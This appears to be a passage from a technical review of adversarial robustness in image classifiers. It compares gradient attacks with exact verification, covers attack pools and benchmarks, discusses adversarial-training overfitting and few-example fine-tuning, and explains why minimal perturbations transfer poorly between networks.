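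| Attack | 50 units: average ratio | 50 units: worst ratio | 50 + 15 units: average ratio | 50 + 15 units: worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |

Croce and Hein's random search over linear regions found the exact minimum for all 50 images on both networks. On each network, the best of the three attacks in the table was close to optimal on only about 70% of the images. On the rest the gap was significant, and on a few it was large. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on the smaller network, the worst image accounts for about a third of the total excess over the 50 images (0.45 of 1.35). L-BFGS was the worst of the three attacks on one network and the best on the other, so a ranking of attacks on one network may not hold on another.

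### A pool of seven attacks

Combining attacks reduces the gap. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on each image, kept the smallest perturbation, and compared it with the exact L∞ minimum from MIPVerify. They published the results as the UG100 dataset, which researchers can use to test new attacks against known optima.

They used three architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, with between 100 and 1,800 ReLUs. They trained each one in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with extra steps to make the network easier to verify. On average, the pool's perturbations were 4.09% larger than the minimum on MNIST and 2.21% larger on CIFAR-10. Averages for individual networks ranged from 0.26% to 8.76%.

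The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, but a version of the pool with faster settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The faster version's perturbations were 4.65% and 2.04% too large, so extra computation for the attacks brought little or no improvement on these networks.

The individual attacks were much less accurate than the pool:

| Attack (slower settings) | Average excess over the minimum, MNIST | Average excess over the minimum, CIFAR-10 |
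|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Basic iterative method | 11% | 20% |
| All seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start. With these settings, it found adversarial examples for only 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, and its average excludes the other 8%.

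An attack that does poorly on average can still improve a pool of attacks. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. On MNIST its average was worse than PGD's, but removing it raised the pool's excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, while removing PGD raised it only to 4.3%. The basic iterative method fails on much the same images as PGD, so either can largely replace the other. FGSM and random noise added nothing to the pool. Three well-chosen attacks did nearly as well as all seven, with an excess of 4.7% on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10.

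The 509% for Brendel and Bethge's attack on CIFAR-10 is probably due to poor tuning, because the faster settings, which used larger steps, reduced it to 51%.

Marro and Lombardi also report that the pool came within 1/255 (one step of image brightness) of the minimum distortion for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. One step can still be a large relative error. If the minimum is 2/255, a perturbation one step above it is 50% too large.

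The pool's error was fairly predictable. A straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact ones explained more than 99% of the variance on average, so one could correct for the typical overestimate. Extreme cases were harder to predict. Marro and Lombardi fitted lines meant to lie above 99% of the exact distances, but for one adversarially trained MNIST network, the line lay above only 90% of them on images not used in the fit.

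### What the unsolved cases could hide

These averages leave out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images that MIPVerify did not solve to optimality. For one CIFAR-10 network, the solver proved only 56% of its answers optimal. Leaving these images out may make the attacks look closer to optimal than they are, since images that are hard for the solver may also be hard for the attacks. If the pool's perturbations were 30% too large on the missing MNIST images, the overall excess would rise from 4.1% to about 7.2%.

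MIPVerify solved every image for all three versions of one CIFAR-10 architecture, which allows a partial check on the effect of leaving out unsolved images elsewhere. The pool's excess on this architecture was between 2.1% and 3.1%, close to the overall CIFAR-10 average. This suggests that leaving out the unsolved images doesn't conceal a very large error, but the architecture had fewer than 500 ReLUs and may have been easier for both the attacks and the solver.

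### How many vulnerable images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues measured the shortfall at a fixed perturbation budget by comparing the error rate under PGD with the exact error rate from MIPVerify. All the networks in the next table had certified training. The small MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs and the large one has 48,064. A range means MIPVerify timed out on some images.

The error rates include images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves these out and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images on which PGD failed.

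| Network | L∞ budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Small, MNIST | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Small, MNIST | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Small, MNIST | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Large, MNIST | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
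| Large, MNIST | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

At a budget of 0.4, PGD underestimated the error rate by almost ten percentage points. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it underestimated the rate by less than two points, partly because the network already misclassified 39% of the images without an attack and relatively few of the rest were vulnerable. PGD still missed at least 15% of those vulnerable images.

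To find out which adversarial examples PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues grouped MNIST images by their exact minimum distortion and ran PGD once on each image from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that distortion approached the budget. This would be expected if a nearby adversarial example leaves more room within the budget for others, making a random start more likely to lead to one.

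More restarts do not always solve the problem. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a small convolutional network that only seemed robust on an image of an 8. At a budget of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no perturbation that changed the label.

### Reconciling distances with missed images

A small error in distance can hide many or few vulnerable images, depending on how many have a minimum distortion just below the budget. Suppose an attack's perturbations are always larger than necessary by a fraction r. At a budget of ε, the attack misses every image with a minimum distortion between ε/(1 + r) and ε. If the minimum distortions are spread evenly from 0 to 2ε, the share of all images that it misses is

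> ½ · r / (1 + r)

For r = 4%, the attack misses 1.9% of all images, or 3.8% of the vulnerable ones. But if all the minimum distortions lie between 0.9ε and 1.1ε, it misses 19% of all images.

The share of vulnerable images that an attack misses can also be used to estimate how much too large its perturbations are. If they exceed the smallest possible perturbations by a fraction r, and those smallest sizes are spread evenly from 0 to ε across the vulnerable images, the attack misses a share r/(1 + r) of the images. PGD missed 11% on the small MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, which implies perturbations about 12% too large. It missed 15% to 18% on the small CIFAR-10 network, which implies 18% to 22%. At these budgets, the estimates are close to the 11% and 19% that Marro and Lombardi measured for PGD alone, although their networks were different and the assumption of an even spread is crude.

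The result at a budget of 0.4 fits less well. To miss 43% of the vulnerable images under the same assumption, PGD's perturbations would have to be 75% too large. Perhaps the minimum distortions cluster just below 0.4, since certified training is meant to push them past the budget and may fall slightly short. PGD was probably also worse at attacking this network. Tjeng and colleagues found that, for images with the same minimum distortion, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets.

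They point out that someone could exploit the first effect by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible are close to the limit. The network would look robust to PGD at that budget but would be vulnerable to a better search.

An average error of 4% may also come from a few bad results. Suppose the attack is exact on nine images in ten and 40% too high on the tenth. If minimum distortions are spread evenly from 0 to 2ε, the attack misses 1.4% of images, slightly fewer than if every perturbation were 4% too large. The estimate of robust accuracy therefore hardly depends on whether the error is concentrated in a few images, but the estimate for a single image can be badly wrong.

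### When the error changes a comparison

If an attack overestimates distances by the same percentage on two networks, the error cancels in the ratio between them. This nearly happened when Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training. In the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex solved on both networks, adversarial training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The increase in exact distance proves that, in these cases, the defence did more than make adversarial examples harder to find.

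The exact search mattered more for individual inputs. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the network easier to fool, reducing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example by 12.8% on average. The attack's typical error was about as large, so the attack alone could not have established this reduction.

The errors do not always cancel. For all six architectures that Marro and Lombardi tested, their pool of attacks was less accurate after adversarial training than after ordinary training. On one MNIST architecture, the pool's excess over the optimum rose from 4.5% to 8.8%, so it would overstate the benefit of adversarial training there by about 4%.

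Evaluating networks with an attack can sometimes reverse their robustness ranking. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) found that training on larger perturbations raised the proven accuracy at the smallest test budget but lowered the accuracy under PGD, so someone who relied on PGD would have chosen the less robust network.

### The verifier's share of the gap

When exact search is too slow, researchers often have only an attack's upper bound on robust accuracy and a lower bound from an incomplete verifier, which uses a relaxation without splitting it into cases. Much of the gap between the two bounds can come from robust inputs that the verifier failed to certify, rather than from adversarial examples that the attack missed.

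Tjeng and colleagues computed exact error rates for the small MNIST network. At a budget of 0.1, PGD gave an error rate of 4.11%, the exact rate was 4.38%, and the best earlier certified upper bound was 5.82%. Looseness in the certified bound therefore accounted for about 84% of the gap between it and the PGD rate. At a budget of 0.4, the three figures were 39.22%, 48.98% and 62.49%, and looseness in the bound accounted for 58% of the gap.

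Both networks had been trained to make that kind of bound tight. On two tiny MNIST networks without such training, the best certified lower bound on the L∞ distance to a chosen wrong class averaged less than half the exact distance over 100 images. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) likewise reports that common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some inputs that complete verifiers can prove robust, especially when the network's training did not target the relaxation the verifier uses.

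### From small networks to large ones

The exact comparisons show that even on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, a strong gradient attack can get stuck in a local minimum and return a perturbation more than 40% larger than the smallest one. They also show that a pool of different attacks is more reliable than a single attack, and that result doesn't seem specific to small networks.

These results are much weaker evidence for the size of the gap on a modern classifier. Marro and Lombardi chose their architectures partly so that MIPVerify could finish, and their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were only 48% to 56% accurate. The gap did not clearly grow with the number of ReLUs, but we can infer little about networks with millions of ReLUs from a range of 100 to 1,800.

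Certified training allows exact tests on larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues found that at a budget of 0.3, PGD missed 34% of the vulnerable images on the large MNIST network and 21% on the small one, but at 0.1 it missed a smaller share on the large network. Since certified training also changes how the network behaves around each image, we can't infer from either result how PGD would do on an ordinary network of the same size.

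Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a defence on a small network first. They argue that a defence that fails on large problems will probably fail on small ones too, where an exact solver can find the failure. The test is useful for rejecting bad defences, but a defence that passes may still fail on a larger network.

For larger networks, a better attack can show that an earlier one fell short, but not how far it was from the optimum. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, attacked an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units by solving a semidefinite program, a relaxation that replaces the original variables with vectors, and rounding the result to a perturbation. This attack found more adversarial examples than PGD, but each program took about 200 seconds, and each image required one program for every pair of classes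 they considered. BaB-Attack also found adversarial examples that strong gradient attacks had missed, but it left most of its test images undecided.

Awasthi and colleagues proved a limit on the shortfall for simpler classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Their algorithm either finds an adversarial example within γ times the budget or proves that none exists within the budget. γ grows only as the square root of log n, where n is the number of inputs. For two-layer ReLU networks, they proved a similar guarantee only under conditions on the solution of each semidefinite program, and one can't check those conditions in advance from the network.

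Recent evaluations still use an attack's distance in place of the unknown minimum. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks that search for the smallest perturbation and uses their distances to plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Exact solvers don't remove all uncertainty either. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) found that the guarantees of leading verifiers can fail when the deployed network uses different arithmetic.

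## What near-optimal perturbations are needed for

If perturbations are slightly larger than necessary, a comparison of two similar defences can rank them in the wrong order. Adversarial training can tolerate this error, and an attacker who wants to fool several networks at once should avoid the smallest perturbation.

### Ranking defences at every budget

Benchmarks usually rank defences by robust accuracy at one budget, such as 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10. A robustness curve instead plots robust accuracy at every budget ε. If the smallest known perturbations for four correctly classified images have sizes 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, the curve starts at 100%, is at 50% when ε is 0.5, and reaches zero at 1.1.

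Which of two defences is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* compares 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each dataset. At the usual L2 budget, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.1% for a network trained against L∞ perturbations and 58.9% for one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together. At larger budgets, the second network was more robust. Across the budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking. Some of these moves may mean little, because few images remain robust at large budgets and a handful can decide the order.

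*Adversarial Frontiers* ranks defences by the area under each curve, so it doesn't have to choose a budget. The ranking still depends heavily on the norm. On CIFAR-10, the top defence under L∞ ranked 16th under L2, and the top defence under L2 ranked 12th under L∞.

### The attack frontier

For large networks, nobody knows the true curve. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, replace it with the best result of a pool of attacks. They run every attack on every image and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. The resulting curve is the attack frontier. They then score each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

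> index = (ρ₀·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀·ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. The score is called the Attack Optimality Index. It is 1 if the attack matches the frontier at every budget and 0 if the attack never succeeds within ε₀.

An attack can have an index of 99% even if its perturbations are, on average, 10% larger than the smallest known ones. The area under a curve equals the average perturbation size over all images, counting misclassified images as zero and anything above ε₀ as ε₀. Suppose a network classifies every image correctly, the smallest known perturbations average 0.03, and the most robust image requires 0.10. An attack whose perturbations average 0.033, or 10% more, has an index of 0.067/0.07, or 96%. If the most robust image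 required 0.30 and the averages stayed the same, the index would be 99%. One unusually robust image can therefore raise the index of every attack.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The best average scores on CIFAR-10 were 93.2% for L1, 92.9% for L2 and 97.6% for L∞. Since no attack reached 100%, even the best ones missed smaller perturbations that others found.

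An attack's implementation could matter more than the choice of algorithm. The L1 version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation but only about 26% in another library, which used five random starts instead of one and so ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, one implementation of Auto-PGD scored 36.2% using cross-entropy, while another scored 95.9% using the DLR loss.

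### Choosing a set of attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers* looks for combinations of attacks that approach the frontier with a limited number of queries (forward or backward passes). The method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per added query. The paper chose the combinations using 17 defences and tested them on the other 13.

With 4,000 queries per image, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 defences. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so its curve joins the results at ten budgets with straight lines, which adds some error. But in a direct comparison at the usual L2 budget, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13. With 12,000 queries, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% for one ImageNet defence. Under L∞,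 it matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual budget on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average.

The frontier is only the best result found, and nobody has proved it optimal. If every attack in the pool gets stuck at the same local minimum, they all score 100%, however far they are from the true minimum. The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contained only gradient attacks, so its frontier is unreliable for defences that mask their gradients. Even on small networks, Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks did not, on average, quite reach the exact minimum.

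### How close a ranking requires

An attack can rank two defences correctly only if its errors are smaller than the difference between them. Tripling the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 did not change the ranking by area in six of eight combinations of dataset and norm, and changed it only slightly in the other two. For most comparisons, the choice of norm and budget therefore matters more than the last few per cent of attack strength.

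The order of two defences can change, however, when their robust accuracies are close. At the usual L2 budget, one CIFAR-10 defence had 59.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another had 58.9%. The 12,000-query combination lowered the first figure to 58.6% and left the second unchanged, which reversed the order. But these gaps are only three or four images out of 1,000, so a different sample of test images could reverse it again.

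*Adversarial Frontiers* suggests saving queries by rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve. However, a better attack might lower the established defence's curve too. Proving that one network is more robust than another requires an attack on the weaker network and a verifier's lower bound for the stronger one.

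### Training against a weak search

Adversarial training lowers the loss at whatever perturbation its search finds. If the search finds the single worst perturbation of an image, the gradient of the loss at that point is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small enough update makes the network more robust on that image. If the search finds a weaker perturbation instead, the worst-case loss may stay the same or even rise after the update.

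Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, showed that a network can learn to resist one attack without becoming much more robust. They used an MNIST network and an L∞ budget of 20/255. One attack was Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS method. The other solved a linear program for the nearest adversarial example in the linear region around the image, aiming only at the second most likely class. They fine-tuned one copy of the network on examples from each attack and then measured how many test images each attack could break:

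| Network | Broken by L-BFGS | Broken by the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the vulnerable images when measured with L-BFGS, but almost all of the vulnerability remained when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the attack. The third network did better on both tests, but the linear program was used both to generate its training examples and to run the stricter test, so the 5.03% result may also make it look more robust than it is. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuning on linear-program examples lowered the share of vulnerable images only from 61.5% to 59.6%.

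### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter described an extreme version in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. When the attack started from the unperturbed image, the network learned to resist FGSM, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. They called this catastrophic overfitting. A one-step attack uses a single gradient, so the network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface until that gradient no longer points towards damaging perturbations.

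Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44%. A slightly longer step raised it to 46%, about the same as training with seven PGD steps, but with a step of 16/255 accuracy collapsed again. Wong and colleagues also used PGD to test the network on a few training images during training, so they could stop when accuracy suddenly fell. Later that year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that random starts help mainly because they make the perturbations smaller on average. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the network's gradients at nearby points. The inner search therefore doesn't have to be close to optimal, as long as training can't easily produce a network on which the search fails.

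Robust overfitting has a different cause. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, also from 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step PGD. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its error on attacked training images kept falling. The network had learned to resist attacks on its training images in a way that did not carry over to new ones, so a stronger search alone would not solve the problem. None of the regularisation or data augmentation methods that Rice and colleagues tried did better on its own than stopping training early. Later work reduced the problem by averaging the weights from different stages of training and adding augmented or generated images.

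### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Exact solvers are too slow to supply the perturbations for ordinary adversarial training. In the lecture *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*, Kronqvist (2024) points out that each adversarial example requires solving a separate mixed-integer program, so finding large numbers of them is infeasible. This raises the question of whether a few would be enough for training.

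Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, developed a method for using 10 to 50 examples. It looks for the smallest change to the weights W that corrects every example without raising the loss on the training set:

> minimise ‖W − W₀‖₂², subject to margin(x̃; W) ≥ 10⁻⁵ for every adversarial example x̃, and training loss(W) ≤ training loss(W₀)

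W₀ stands for the original weights. The constraints are too complicated to handle directly, so the method replaces them with linear approximations and solves the resulting quadratic program. It then adds new approximations at the solution and repeats this up to 20 times. It also tries points between the old and new weights, and picks one that balances correcting the examples against keeping the training loss low.

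Although the idea comes from work on exact solvers, Zhao and Kronqvist used examples from PGD in these experiments, choosing for each class the perturbed images that the network had misclassified most badly. Their results therefore don't show whether MIP-optimal examples would work better.

Ten examples raised the accuracy of an MNIST network with 162,710 parameters under PGD with a budget of 0.1 from 4% to 46%, and 50 examples raised it to 66%. Accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changed. Adding 50 examples to the ordinary training data gave an accuracy under PGD of only 5.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network, the best result was a rise from 30.5% to 43.9%.

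Zhao and Kronqvist also prove that correcting some finite set of adversarial examples would make the network robust on every training image it already classifies correctly. The proof covers the space around each image with small balls, each centred on a corrected example. If each ball had a radius of a tenth of the L∞ budget, covering the space around a single MNIST image would take 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. The gain from ten examples must therefore come from corrections that carry over to other images, an effect that isn't part of the proof.

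### Did the weakness disappear or move?

The tests used only FGSM and the same version of PGD that had supplied the examples, so they can't rule out overfitting to the attack. The CIFAR-10 results give some reason to suspect it. PGD took only three steps and left the original network with 30.5% accuracy, whereas stronger attacks usually reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to about zero. PGD did more damage than FGSM before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on 20 or more examples, FGSM did more in every setting tested. A one-step attack that beats a longer one is a common warning sign of gradient masking, although it may also mean that the three steps were too short.

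The most direct test with exact solutions comes from a bachelor's thesis, Tjhay (2021), in *Improving the robustness of Deep Neural Networks using adversarial examples*. The network had only 24 hidden ReLUs. Tjhay used Fischetti and Jo's mixed-integer program to find 450 optimal adversarial examples, retrained the network in two ways, and then solved new programs for 100 images on each network:

| Network | Accuracy on adversarial examples for the original network | Average size of the smallest new perturbation |
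|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 2.04 |
| Retrained from scratch with the 450 examples added | 90.8% | 2.01 |
| Training continued on the examples and their 50 original images | 79.1% | 2.65 |

Retraining from scratch corrected the most old adversarial examples, but the new smallest perturbations were slightly smaller than before, so the model had become vulnerable to different perturbations instead. Continuing from the existing weights corrected fewer of the old examples but made the model somewhat less vulnerable, increasing the average size of the smallest perturbation by 30%.

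The 90.8% may not show that the network learned from the adversarial examples. Retraining from scratch produces a different network, and perturbations that barely fool one network often fail on another. Tjhay did not retrain a network from scratch without the added examples, so it is unclear how much of the 90.8% came from the change of network alone.

### Why the smallest perturbation transfers badly

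Transfer depends on both the direction and the size of a perturbation. Suppose networks A and B are linear near an image, and the minimum L2 distortion is 0.12 for each. If θ is the angle between the directions that lower their margins fastest, a perturbation in A's direction must have length

> 0.12 / cos θ

to fool B. At 60°, this is 0.24, twice the minimum for A. Unless the two directions are identical, A's smallest perturbation doesn't reach B's decision boundary. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiment, in which transfer became common only after they enlarged the perturbations.

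Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for making perturbations larger than necessary. The penalty becomes

> c · max(0, margin(x + δ) + κ)

so the attack keeps pushing until the best wrong class leads by κ. If the margin starts at 1.2 and falls by 10 per unit of distance, κ = 1.2 doubles the perturbation from 0.12 to 0.24. Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples with a larger κ transferred more often.

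A perturbation at the exact minimum can fail even on the network it was made for. Bastani and colleagues found that rounding pixels to whole brightness steps often restored the correct label, so when they generated examples for fine-tuning, they required the wrong class to lead by 3 in the linear program. The lead for L-BFGS was only 0.15, and rounding still undid 8.3% of its adversarial examples. Tjhay found that exact solutions sometimes satisfied the required 20% lead with all ten outputs at zero, so the network gave no label. Requiring the target's output to be at least 0.01 fixed this but could make the perturbation larger.

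Such a perturbation is overfitted in the sense that its success on one network overstates its success on others, much as training accuracy can overstate test accuracy. Suppose each network's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 2, all at right angles. If an attacker follows network A's gradient, the private part accounts for four fifths of the fall in A's margin but has no effect on B's. If both networks have the same minimum distortion, the perturbation must be five times that minimum to fool B.

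Averaging the gradients of 16 networks reduces the private part from 2 to 0.5, because the private directions mostly cancel. The perturbation then needs to be only 2.5 times the minimum to fool a new network. More networks help as more training examples help a classifier. But even with unlimited networks, the factor can't fall below √5, or about 2.2, because the new network's private direction remains unknown.

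Making a perturbation larger does not help it fool other networks if its direction is specific to the network it was built for, as with Nakkiran's examples, which almost never fooled a newly trained network.
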